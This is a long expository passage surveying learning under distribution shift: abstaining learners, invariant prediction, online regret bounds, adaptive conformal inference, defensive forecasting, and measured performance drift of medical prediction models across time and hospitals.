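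### Learners that may abstain

A guarantee under arbitrary change must either assume some structure or, as *Learning When to Stop* (2026) puts it, give up on committing to an action everywhere. Goldwasser and colleagues chose the second course. Their learner receives labelled training cases and a batch of unlabelled new cases, and may decline to label some of them. It has to meet two conditions:

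- It abstains on at most a fraction ε of cases from the training distribution.
- In deployment, the probability that it gives a label and the label is wrong is at most ε.

The second condition holds for any deployment distribution, as long as the labelling rule is the same as in training and belongs to a class of finite VC dimension.

Suppose a patient is ill exactly when a certain reading lies between two unknown limits, and the training data contain both ill and healthy patients. Any new reading between the lowest and highest readings of the known ill patients must also mean illness. The uncertain readings are those between the lowest or highest ill reading and the nearest healthy reading beyond it, and a learner that abstains on these makes no errors.

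For larger classes, the method first fits a rule h to the training data. It then searches the class for another rule that agrees with h on almost all training cases but disagrees with it on many new ones. Since the training data cannot show which rule is right, the learner abstains wherever they disagree and repeats the search until no such rule remains.

To stay safe, the learner abstains more as the shift grows. Its rate of abstention in deployment can exceed its rate in training by up to the total variation distance between the two distributions. When there are no old patients in training and half the new patients are old, that distance is 1/2, so the learner may leave half of the new patients to a doctor. It also needs more data. With n training cases, ε is of order √(ν/n) instead of the usual ν/n, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. For ν = 10 and n = 100,000,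 ε is 1 percent instead of 0.01 percent, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the best common rule errs on a fraction η of cases in both distributions, the learner cannot reduce the combined rate of errors and abstentions below the order of √η, so that rate can be around 10 percent even when η is 1 percent.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan studied a cruder form of abstention, in which the learner accepts or rejects the new cases as a whole. It must accept if their features have the same distribution as in training, and if it accepts, its predictor must be accurate on them. One version averages the features, their squares and their products over the new cases, and rejects if any average is too far from the value expected from training. This works efficiently when the training features follow a well-behaved distribution such as the normal one. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary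 Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that such learners reject entire test sets for a tiny amount of shift. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan also prove that when no rule is perfect on both distributions, an accepted predictor's error must grow in proportion to λ, even if the learner can reject.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that learning when to reject a whole batch of new cases is as hard as learning when to reject single cases, if nothing is known about the training distribution. A learner that rejects a batch has found some difference between the old and new cases. Splitting the cases into regions and running the learner again on each turns that weak signal into a judgement on single cases. Efficient learning of either kind would therefore solve problems that researchers consider intractable,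 even for rules that divide cases by a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. The difficulty disappears if, before seeing the new batch, the learner may choose cases and ask for their labels.

Two papers from November 2026 are about a learner that predicts the labels of cases arriving one at a time. Some cases are independent draws from one clean distribution, an adversary inserts the others, and the learner never finds out which are which. It may abstain freely on inserted cases but should rarely do so on clean ones. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) assumes that all labels follow one fixed rule. If the learner knows the clean distribution and the class of possible rules has VC dimension 1, in a million cases it makes at most 48 mistakes and on average abstains on at most two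 clean cases. If a learner of threshold rules could not abstain, an adversary could make it err every time.

A learner that does not know the clean distribution can make fewer mistakes only by abstaining more often. If the class has VC dimension 1 and the adversary plans every insertion in advance, the learner can keep both mistakes and abstentions to the order of √T in T cases, or about 1,000 of each in a million, up to constants. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no method can do better for all classes of this dimension. In this version the clean cases need only be exchangeable, so the adversary may even choose them, as long as they arrive in random order.

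Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, drops the assumption that a fixed rule determines the labels and lets the adversary choose them too. The learner's mistakes are then bounded only relative to those of the best rule in hindsight. For suitable classes, the learner makes at most on the order of T^(2/3) more mistakes than that rule and about as many needless abstentions. As in Blanchard and Jaillet's theorem, the best rule may itself be wrong half the time. Abstention protects a learner against unfamiliar cases, but the learner has no reason to abstain when a familiar case has a new outcome.

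### Relations that hold in several places

Another approach trains on data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and keeps only the relations that are the same in all of them. Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, name invariant prediction and invariant risk minimisation as examples. Invariant prediction looks for a set of features such that the distribution of the label given those features is the same in every environment. Invariant risk minimisation looks for a transformation of the features such that the same predictor is the best choice in every environment.

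Suppose ward 4 of one hospital takes the most complicated fractures, while ward 4 of another takes the simplest. Being in ward 4 then predicts a long stay in the first hospital and a short one in the second, whereas the type of fracture predicts the length of stay in the same way in both. A predictor trained on the pooled data may use both features, while an invariant predictor would drop the ward, in the hope that a relationship that holds in every known hospital reflects the causes of a long stay and will therefore hold in the next one.

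But a relation that is unstable can look stable when the learner has seen only a few environments. Suppose one blood reading is on average 8 points higher in ill patients than in healthy ones at the first hospital and 6 points higher at the second. Another reading is 2 points higher at the first and 4 points higher at the second. Neither difference is stable, yet the sum of the two readings is 10 points higher in ill patients at both hospitals. At a third hospital the differences might be 5 and 1, so the sum would be only 6 points higher. More unstable features can be combined in more ways, so the learner needs more environments to rule out all the combinations that only look stable. If the environments are alike in some respect, the learner also cannot tell which relations depend on it. For example, data from twenty hospitals in the same decade cannot show whether a relation will hold in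 the next decade.

Shoeibi and colleagues found a difference of this sort in data on gene activity, where a relation held across kinds of cell but not over time. They trained predictors of how strongly genes would respond to an intervention, using measurements from two days after it began. For a linear predictor tested on the same kind of cell, the rank correlation between predictions and responses was 0.44. A predictor trained on a second kind of cell still reached 0.40. When the first predictor was tested on measurements from day seven, its correlation fell to 0.01.

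The design may partly explain the size of this contrast. The response was defined as the change from day two to day seven, so a high reading on day two tends to lower it and a high reading on day seven tends to raise it. However, Shoeibi and colleagues report the same pattern with labels recomputed in another way. They also found that the relationships between the features and the label were similar in both kinds of cell but changed sharply over time. That comparison can serve as a warning only to someone who already has labelled data from the later date.

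### Predictions that change what they predict

Predictions often change how people and networks behave, but they don't affect the pebbles in Bernoulli's urn. In Seldin's example, a network operator reroutes traffic away from links where congestion is predicted, which changes the delays that the next predictor will learn from.

Suppose the delay on a link would be 60 milliseconds if nobody predicted anything, and each millisecond of predicted delay diverts enough traffic to remove half a millisecond. The actual delay is then 60 − p/2, where p is the prediction. An operator who first predicts 60 sees a delay of 30. If the operator retrains on the latest data each time, the next prediction is 30 and the delay is 45, then the prediction is 45 and the delay is 37.5, and so on towards 40. A prediction of 40 produces a delay of 40, so the predictor is then accurate on the data it causes.

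Retraining does not always lead to stable predictions. Suppose each predicted millisecond reduces the delay by a full millisecond, so that a prediction of p produces a delay of 60 − p. A prediction of 60 produces 0, a prediction of 0 produces 60, and an operator who always trusts the latest data alternates between them forever. Averaging all the data works better here, because the mean of 60 and 0 is 30, and a prediction of 30 comes true. Old data, which are harmful under drift, steady the predictions in this example. An operator who sees only the changing delays cannot easily tell whether drift or the predictions themselves are causing the changes, and both methods assume that traffic will keep responding to predictions in the same way.

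Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an adversary trying to do the most damage, such as a spammer, can find a single error and repeat it. If a filter has an error rate of 3 percent and copies of one message that it misses come to make up half of all mail, its error rate rises to 51.5 percent. In experiments with handwritten letters, they imitated such a spammer by repeating test images that the classifier got wrong. Their learner can defend against this attack because it examines the unlabelled batch and finds a suspicious cluster of near-identical cases. A learner that decides in advance where to abstain cannot, since each copy looks like an ordinary message.

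That defence assumes that the spammers move first and the learner then decides where to abstain, but spammers will also find out which messages the filter rejects. The online results partly allow for this. Montasser's guarantee holds against adversaries who choose each inserted case after seeing all the learner's earlier decisions, and Blanchard and colleagues prove a similar one for some classes of rules, including linear ones. Their methods also work when a label stays hidden after an abstention, as when nobody opens a message that the filter has set aside. The clean messages must still keep coming from the same distribution, whatever the filter does.

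## Prediction with no assumption about how the data arise

Research on online learning has produced guarantees that hold for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the learner's method and wants to do as much harm as possible. In exchange, the guarantees only compare the learner's record so far with the records of other methods, or with a target such as 90 percent coverage, and do not limit how often the learner errs.

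### A game against an opponent

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, describe prediction as a repeated game. The learner starts with N rules, which they call experts. Suppose an email service has 100 rules for recognising spam. Each round has four steps:

1. The opponent chooses a message and its true label, and the learner sees what each rule guesses.
2. The learner makes its own guess.
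3. The opponent reveals the true label.
4. The learner and every rule incur a loss between 0 and 1, here 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one.

As in Hanneke's online setting, the learner sees each label after guessing it, but here no fixed function has to produce the labels. The learner tries to keep its regret small, where regret is its total loss minus that of the best single rule in hindsight.

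If one of the 100 rules never errs, the learner can follow the majority of the rules that have made no mistake so far. Each mistake the learner makes eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so it makes at most six. If no rule is perfect, this method may eliminate them all. The learner can instead halve a rule's weight each time that rule errs and follow the weighted majority. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's bound implies that the learner then makes at most 2,425 mistakes if the best rule makes 1,000.

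A learner that does not use chance cannot bring that factor below two. The opponent can work out each guess in advance and choose the opposite label, so the learner is wrong every time. If two of the rules are "always spam" and "never spam", one of them is right in at least half of the rounds. To do better, the learner has to choose at random, so that the opponent may know its probabilities but not its guess.

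### Exponential weights

Let Lᵢ be the total loss of rule i so far. The exponential-weights algorithm gives the rule a weight of exp(−ηLᵢ), where the learning rate η is a positive number, and follows each rule with a probability proportional to its weight. Koolen, in *Machine Learning Theory. Lecture 7*, calls this version Hedge. The proof of its regret bound follows the sum of the weights:

1. Let Wₜ be the sum after t rounds. Every weight starts at 1, so W₀ = N.
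2. After T rounds the sum is at least the weight of the best rule. If that rule's total loss is L*, then W_T ≥ exp(−ηL*).
3. In each round the learner multiplies every rule's weight by exp(−η × the rule's loss). The sum changes by the average of these factors, with each rule counted in proportion to its weight. This average is at most exp(−ηℓₜ + η²/8), where ℓₜ is the learner's expected loss in that round.
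4. Over T rounds, W_T ≤ N exp(−ηL + Tη²/8), where L is the learner's total expected loss.
5. Combining this with step 2 gives L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + Tη/8.

The right-hand side is smallest for η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

L − L* ≤ √((T/2) ln N).

Step 3 uses the lemma from the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, where the messages were random. Here the lemma applies to the learner's random choice of rule, so the messages can be anything.

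With 100 rules and 10,000 rounds, the bound is √(5,000 × 4.605), or about 152. The learner makes on average at most 152 more errors than the best rule, or 0.015 per round. The best learning rate is about 0.061, so each additional error lowers a rule's weight by about 6 percent. A million rules would raise the bound only to 263. Over a million rounds with 100 rules, the regret is at most 0.0015 per round.

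No method can guarantee much less regret. If every label is a coin toss, any learner makes 5,000 errors on average in 10,000 rounds. If the 100 rules also guess at random, the best of them will make only about 4,875 errors, so the learner's regret is about 125. Koolen gives a general lower bound of the same order as the upper one.

Dividing the regret bound by T gives √(ln N / (2T)), almost the same expression as the margin of error for choosing among N rules with i.i.d. data. That margin limits the chosen rule's risk on new cases, whereas the regret bound covers only the rounds already played.

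The best learning rate depends on T, which the learner may not know. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) proves that the learner can keep regret below √(T ln N) for every T, or about 215 in the example, by lowering the rate over time. The bound can be much lower when some rule makes few errors. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that a learner that knows the best rule will make 100 errors can keep its regret below 35.

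### When every rule does badly

As in Blanchard and Jaillet's theorem, the guarantee is only relative. If all 100 rules are wrong half the time, a learner that makes 5,152 errors in 10,000 rounds still meets it.

The promise is also weak when conditions change. Suppose a hospital has two diagnostic rules. Rule A is right about the first 5,000 patients and wrong about the next 5,000, who have a new disease with the same symptoms. Rule B is wrong about the first 5,000 and right about the rest. With the best learning rate, exponential weights makes about 30 errors on the first group and about 4,970 on the second, because rule A has fewer total errors than rule B until the very end. Each rule makes 5,000 errors in total, about as many as exponential weights, so the regret is close to zero. Someone who switched from A to B after the first 5,000 patients would have made no errors.

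A stricter standard compares the learner with a sequence of rules that may switch m times. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) calls the difference tracking regret. One way to bound it is to treat every such sequence as a single rule. With N rules, there are at most Nᵐ⁺¹ sequences for each choice of the m switching times, and the regret bound depends on the total number of sequences only through its logarithm. The table gives the result for 100 rules and 10,000 rounds.

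| Switches allowed | Extra errors, at most | Per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 152 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 303 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 587 | 0.059 |
| 20 | 1,092 | 0.109 |
| 100 | 2,260 | 0.226 |

In the hospital example, a learner that allows for one switch between the two rules would make at most about 230 errors instead of 5,000. Listing all the sequences is impractical, but the Fixed Share algorithm achieves a similar bound. After each round, it redistributes a small part of the total weight equally among the rules, so no rule's weight becomes too small to recover. The bound in *Online Learning* also grows roughly as √(Tm), with a logarithmic factor.

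The guarantee disappears if the comparison sequence may switch rules often enough. If it may switch in every round, and some rule is right in each round, it makes no errors, while a learner facing coin tosses still makes 5,000.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Conformal prediction sets lose their coverage guarantee when the data are not exchangeable. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, restored a guarantee of another kind by correcting the sets after every outcome. For 90 percent coverage, ordinary conformal prediction uses a fixed error level α of 0.1. The adaptive version uses a level αₜ that changes after each round:

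αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. The set includes every label if αₜ falls below 0 and is empty if αₜ rises above 1.

The guarantee follows in two steps. Once αₜ is below 0 the set cannot miss, so αₜ rises again, and once it is above 1 the set must miss, so αₜ falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. But αₜ is also its starting value plus γ times the sum of all the differences α − errₜ, so that sum cannot grow without limit either. For any sequence of T cases,

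|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With a starting level of 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T. After 10,000 cases, coverage must be between 88.2 and 91.8 percent. After 1,000 cases it could be as low as 71.9 percent, and the bound doesn't restrict coverage over the first 100. A step size of 0.05 would reduce the bound to 19/T, but the sets would change size more abruptly.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks and showed results for four on which a fixed level clearly failed. The fixed level missed the volatility of Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. On all four stocks, the adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows varied no more than expected if each day had an independent 10 percent chance of a miss.

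The theorem alone does not explain this success, because a useless method has an even better guarantee. Suppose a hospital predicts "any length of stay" for nine patients in a row, gives an empty set for the tenth, and repeats this pattern. Only every tenth set misses, so the share of misses after T patients is within 0.9/T of 10 percent. An opponent can make the adaptive method behave the same way by choosing a stay outside the predicted interval whenever that interval is finite. Each miss then pushes αₜ below 0, and the next nine sets contain every possible stay. The long-run coverage is 90 percent even though every finite interval is wrong.

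The follow-up paper *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter stretches of time. These bounds depend on how far the ideal error level moves during the stretch, but the method can be used without knowing this in advance.

### What coverage guarantees cost

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, use a measure that detects uninformative sets. At each step they take the probability, given the past, that the next set will contain the true label, and they add up the gaps between these probabilities and the target. For every ten patients, the nine-and-one method has a gap of 0.1 nine times and 0.9 once, so its total keeps growing by an average of 0.18 per patient. A small total gap implies good long-run coverage, but the converse is false.

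To keep the total gap small, Liang and colleagues assume that the data are independent, although their distribution may change. Their method compares the recent number of misses with the expected number and recalibrates when the difference is too large to be due to chance. If the distribution changes abruptly k times in T cases, the total gap is about √((k + 1)T), ignoring constants and logarithms. Over 10,000 cases, the gap averages 1 percentage point per case with no change, 2 points with three changes and 5 points with 24.

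When the distribution of the scores changes gradually, the average gap per case is about 1/√T plus the cube root of the average drift (the change in that distribution) per case. At a drift of 0.00001 per case, the second term is about 2 percentage points and does not shrink as T grows. The best window for estimating a drifting death rate also leaves an error proportional to the cube root of the drift. Liang and colleagues prove that no method of this type can do substantially better. Neither their method nor Mazzetto and Upfal's requires knowing the rate of drift in advance.

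Protection against an opponent can also make predictions worse when there is none. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, ask how large the total gap must be on i.i.d. data for methods that must keep the share of misses within κT^(−β) of the target on every sequence. Here κ is a constant, and a larger β means a stricter requirement. Ordinary split conformal prediction has a total gap of order √T on i.i.d. data. Another method can match this order and still meet the requirement when β is at most 1/2, but for larger β the total gap of any method that meets it must grow at least as fast as T^β.

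The threshold is at 1/2 because of ordinary random variation. If each of 10,000 independent cases has a 10 percent chance of a miss, the number of misses has a standard deviation of 30. For κ = 1/2, the requirement with β = 0.3 allows a deviation of about 315 misses, so it almost never affects the predictions. With β = 0.7 it allows only about 8, so the method has to keep cancelling normal fluctuations.

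The best method in Gui and colleagues' analysis uses ordinary conformal sets except when the next outcome could break a limit. If one more miss would break the upper limit, it outputs every label, and if one more hit would break the lower limit, it outputs the empty set. Adaptive conformal inference with decreasing steps also satisfies such requirements, but its total gap grows as T^((1+β)/2), which is faster than necessary for every β between 0 and 1. At β = 1/2, it grows as T^(3/4) instead of T^(1/2).

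*The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) studies a limit on misses that applies at every moment. In one example, an inspector lists the faults predicted as possible for each part and must immediately correct any fault missing from the list. The budget for corrections starts at zero and grows by one before every tenth part, so the number of misses after t parts can never exceed t/10. The first nine lists must therefore include every possible fault.

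This limit makes prediction sets larger even if the data are i.i.d. and the inspector knows their distribution exactly, because runs of misses still occur by chance. Under some conditions on how set size depends on coverage, the smallest possible total increase in size is of order log T if only the total at a known final time matters. It is of order T^(1/3) if the expected total has to stay low throughout, and √T if someone picks the worst moment of each run in hindsight. In tests on California house prices, adaptive conformal inference exceeded the limit in every run, by up to 12 misses. Adding a safeguard that outputs every value when the budget is empty prevented all violations and made the intervals 2.9 to 4.1 percent longer on average.

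### Calibration and the bettor

Other guarantees of this kind apply to probability forecasts. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on around 70 percent of the days with a forecast near 70 percent, and likewise for other values. A much weaker requirement is that the average forecast match the overall frequency of rain. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows that a forecaster can meet this requirement on any sequence by copying the previous day, with a forecast of 1 after rain and 0 after a dry day. Each rainy day leads to a forecast of 1 the next day, so the sum of the forecasts differs from the number of rainy days by at most 1, and after T days the averages differ by at most 1/T. If it rains every second day, the average forecast is close to the frequency of rain even though the forecaster is wrong every day.

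Full calibration is harder. The statistician Philip Dawid described an opponent who makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and keeps it dry otherwise. No forecaster can be calibrated against this opponent without randomizing. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra got around this by randomizing the forecasts. According to *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007), Leonid Levin had essentially introduced another solution, which replaces the sharp boundary at 0.5 with tests that vary continuously with the forecast.

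Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, turn the second solution into a game between a forecaster, a bettor called Skeptic, and Reality. In each round:

1. Reality reveals some features of the day.
2. The bettor announces a continuous function S(p), the stake on rain for each possible forecast p. A negative stake is a bet against rain.
3. The forecaster announces p.
4. Reality reveals the outcome y, which is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, and the bettor's capital changes by S(p)(y − p).

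The forecaster can keep the bettor's capital from ever growing. Because S is continuous, it is either zero for some p, always positive or always negative. If S(p) is zero for some p, the forecaster announces that p and the bettor gains nothing. For example, a bettor who stakes 0.6 − p bets on rain at forecasts below 0.6 and against it at higher ones, so the forecaster announces 0.6. If S(p) is always positive, the forecaster announces 1, so y − p is 0 or −1 and the bettor cannot win. If it is always negative, the forecaster announces 0 for the same reason.

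To get calibrated forecasts, the forecaster imagines a bettor who would grow rich if the forecasts were badly calibrated. For example, if it has rained on 70 percent of the days with forecasts near 50 percent, the bettor bets on rain when the forecast is again near 50 percent. The bettor can divide the capital among many such bets to test all forecast levels at once, and can include bets that depend on the features. If the forecasts keep the bettor from growing rich, they are calibrated as far as continuous tests can detect. Against Dawid's opponent, the forecasts approach 50 percent, and someone who measures them with limited precision cannot distinguish those just below 50 percent from those just above.

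Vovk and colleagues compared a forecaster of this kind with the rule of succession on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. Their forecasts were almost identical on the random bits. When the zeros began, the defensive forecasts of a one fell fairly quickly, whereas the rule of succession would still give a one a probability of about 1/4 after all 1,000 zeros. The defensive forecasts rose again when the ones began, but paused around 0.5.

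In a conformal test martingale, a bettor's growing capital is evidence against exchangeability. Here the forecaster sees the bet first and chooses a forecast that makes it unprofitable. The bettor's failure is therefore not evidence that the forecasts are true probabilities. Calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. If it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecast of 30 percent every day is calibrated, even when the morning sky shows which days will be wet.

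### Is it enough to be online?

Shafer (2009), in *Comments on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, concludes from defensive forecasting that good prediction does not require a background distribution. Shafer considers the most crucial question to be "whether the prediction is on-line". The theorems support Shafer's conclusion if good prediction means a record that passes chosen tests. But they require prompt feedback and errors that the learner can survive, and many practical problems do not meet these conditions.

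A weather forecaster learns every evening whether it rained, but suppose the email service learns each label only after another 99 messages. It can rotate through 100 copies of exponential weights, so that each copy has its feedback before its next message. Each copy then has a regret of up to 15 on its 100 messages, and the maximum total regret rises from 152 to about 1,517. An insurer that writes 1,000 policies a year and waits ten years for each outcome, as Bernoulli would have had to for men like Titius, would get no feedback during the first 10,000 rounds. For Liu's hard limits, a fixed delay does not change how the regret grows in the long run, but the delay still has to be short compared with the whole series.

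The learner also needs to see how every rule would have done, but a doctor who chooses between treatments sees only the result of the one given. The doctor's regret can still grow more slowly than the number of patients, but it depends on roughly the square root of the number of treatments instead of the logarithm.

Regret bounds apply to total loss, so later successes can make up for an early disaster. They also require a largest possible loss and grow in proportion to it. If one error can be as bad as 1,000 ordinary ones, the bound for the 100 rules rises from 152 to 152,000. Even if one rule is perfect, the learner may have to make several of the worst errors before identifying it. An email service can tolerate this, but a hospital may not be able to if the errors kill patients, and no one can learn from an error that makes further predictions impossible.

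Shafer's example of a problem that is not online is a juror deciding a single case. Each side's lawyers place the case in a different series of earlier cases, and Shafer accepts that the juror cannot use machine learning to choose between these series.

Even when feedback is prompt and errors do little harm, the guarantees apply only to the predictions made so far. An adaptive method may have covered exactly 90 percent of 10,000 outcomes, but if its next prediction set leaves out any label, the opponent can choose that label. Perdomo and Recht stress that such guarantees do not assume that the past resembles the future. A forecaster who copies yesterday's weather is correcting an earlier error in the running record, regardless of what the weather does tomorrow.

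If the cases are i.i.d., the same record does support a prediction. The learner sets its probabilities before each case arrives, so its expected loss in that round equals the risk of the predictor it is using. Averaged over the 10,000 rounds, this risk is at most 0.015 above that of the best of the 100 rules. Someone who picks one of the 10,000 predictors at random can therefore expect it to do that well on the next case, if that case comes from the same distribution.

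## How learning systems perform under changed conditions

No theorem gives the size of the changes that will occur once a predictor is in use, so researchers have to measure them. Many of the measurements come from medicine, where hospitals keep dated records and often use predictors built elsewhere.

### Ranking patients and stating risks

A medical predictor usually outputs a probability, and researchers judge it by its AUC and its calibration. The AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the predictor is well calibrated, about 20 percent of the patients given a risk of 20 percent have the outcome.

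A model's calibration and its ranking of patients can each fail without the other. Suppose that 10 percent of patients have sepsis at one hospital and 20 percent at another, an example from *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), and that the disease looks the same at both. Moving from the first hospital to the second multiplies every patient's odds of sepsis by (20/80)/(10/90), or 2.25. If a model calibrated at the first hospital gives a patient at the second a 30 percent risk, the true risk is 49 percent. The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUC does too, and adding one constant to everyone's log odds corrects the probabilities. This is a simple form of recalibration, which *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes from retraining because it adjusts the outputs without changing the ranking.

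Covariate shift can instead lower a model's AUC while leaving its risk estimates correct. Suppose a model correctly gives half of a hospital's patients a risk of 10 percent and the other half a risk of 50 percent, which yields an AUC of 0.74. At a hospital where 90 percent of patients belong to the high-risk group, the estimates are still correct, but the AUC falls to 0.57 because most patients now have the same score. So neither a lower AUC nor a steady one is enough to establish whether the relation between features and outcome has changed.

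### Later patients

Over time, a model's calibration often fails while its ranking of cases by risk holds. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes a study of seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years, in which the models' ranking of patients by risk stayed stable but their calibration got worse. Both the frequency of the injury and its relation to the predictors had changed. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), a model of heart-disease risk began to overpredict slightly in later years, in line with a falling incidence in UK primary care.

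*Predicting completion and early dropout in routine-care internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy* tested a model built on patients from 2013 to 2021, unchanged, on patients from 2022 to 2024. Its AUC for predicting who would complete treatment was 0.624 on the earlier patients and 0.643 on the later ones. It predicted that 66.9 percent of the later patients would finish, and 62.4 percent did. Performance changed little, but the model had little accuracy to lose, since an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

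The model in *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Prediction Model for Illness Uncertainty* lost more performance. It predicts how uncertain cancer patients feel about their illness. Its AUC was 0.763 on the training data, 0.724 on other patients from the same period and 0.663 on later patients at the same hospital. The first drop is ordinary overfitting, so the passage of time explains at most the second drop, of 0.061.

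Calibration can also be poor when the patients look the same as before. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* applied a model developed on 928 patients to 152 later ones. Neither the frequency of thirst nor any of the six predictors differed significantly between the groups, and the AUC was 0.88. But the calibration slope was 0.58 instead of the ideal 1, which means the predicted risks were too extreme. The relation between the predictors and thirst may have changed, or the model may have been overfitted from the start, in which case it would have done as badly on new patients from the original period. Moderate changes in the predictors could also have gone undetected in a sample of 152.

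Nobody knows how long a typical medical model stays accurate, because few studies follow one for more than a year. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* found that calibration commonly appeared to decline within 12 to 36 months, although in one study it included, calibration stayed stable for about three years.

Retraining can recover part of the lost performance. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated several years of use, including major disruptions, for a model that predicts which children will need admission to hospital. Predicted and observed risks differed by an average of 5.2 percentage points without retraining and 3.1 points with weekly retraining. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, fell from 0.123 to 0.113. Some of this improvement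 may come from more training data rather than newer data.

An emergency department soon learns which children it admitted, so a model that predicts admissions can be retrained weekly. Labels for rarer and later outcomes arrive too slowly for that, and *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) adds that computing demands and privacy rules often make frequent retraining impractical. Its method instead trains a model to do well in the worst case over a set of possible future changes, which protects only against changes that resemble those in the set. On suicide-risk records from 2005 to 2021, the method was more stable than its competitors through the pandemic and through a change in diagnostic codes. Such a change can alter the relation between recorded features and outcome even if the patients stay the same.

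### Other hospitals

A model may perform almost as well at a new hospital as at the original one, or much worse. In *An interpretable machine learning model for predicting postoperative hypotension*, the AUC was 0.847 at the original hospital and 0.822 for 2,156 patients at another, with a calibration slope of 0.95. *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* studied 328 dialysis patients at four centres and reports an AUC of 0.723 on the data used to build the model. When the researchers held out each centre in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.601 overall and ranged from 0.462 to 0.789. Each centre had only 70 to 100 patients, so chance explains some of that spread.

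How much accuracy a model loses between two settings can also depend on which one it was trained in. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* compared models from three Dutch hospitals, whose AUCs at their own hospitals were between 0.709 and 0.765. Models from another hospital scored 0.003 to 0.068 lower. The model from OLVG, an Amsterdam hospital, did almost as well at Maasstad hospital as Maasstad's own model, but the Maasstad model scored 0.050 lower at OLVG. The study suggests that Maasstad's patients resemble a subset of OLVG's. If so, the OLVG model's training data covered the kinds of patient seen at Maasstad, but some kinds seen at OLVG were rare or missing in the Maasstad model's data. A model trained on pooled data matched the local models at both hospitals but scored 0.054 below the local model at the third, Amsterdam University Medical Center.

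Retraining on some local data can also help here. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a 2021 model whose AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75 at an outside hospital. The review attributes the drop to a different mix of patients. Another model from that year reached an AUC of about 0.82 at a new site after its developers adapted it to data from that site.

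### Do broader models lose less?

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, copying the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images, but those that did best on the old images generally did best on the new ones too. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues found that, across many other benchmarks, accuracy on data similar to the training data predicted accuracy on data that differed from it. The exceptions included a set of tissue images from different hospitals.

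OpenAI's CLIP, a 2021 model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, was an exception to this pattern. CLIP and an older network both scored 76.2 percent on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles and in unusual places, CLIP scored 72.3 percent and the older network 32.6 percent. Alex Fang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the variety of CLIP's training images caused most of this advantage, and that their number and captions contributed little. On this evidence, broad training helps because new cases are then more similar to the training examples.

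Accuracy on familiar data does not reliably predict accuracy on new data when a model relies on a relation that later changes. For example, a ward number may predict a long stay at one hospital and a short one at another. Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that many popular benchmarks do not change such misleading relations enough to lower the accuracy of models that use them. If they are right, the close match between accuracy on familiar and new data is partly due to the choice of benchmarks.

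Adding training data can lower accuracy. Roy, Enam and colleagues (2026), in *Is Exchangeability better than I.I.D. to handle Data Distribution Shifts*, trained networks to outline structures in medical images. Adding images from a similar source improved accuracy on the original source, but adding images from a source with a different distribution lowered it. The networks were small and trained on little data, and a larger network might have learned both sources separately.

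It is less clear whether broad training also preserves calibration in medicine. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* cites a study that followed broadly trained models of health records for up to five years. The models ranked patients better than earlier models did, but the study did not fully report their calibration. Even broad training data cannot include a change in treatment or coding that has not happened yet.

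### Examples in a prompt

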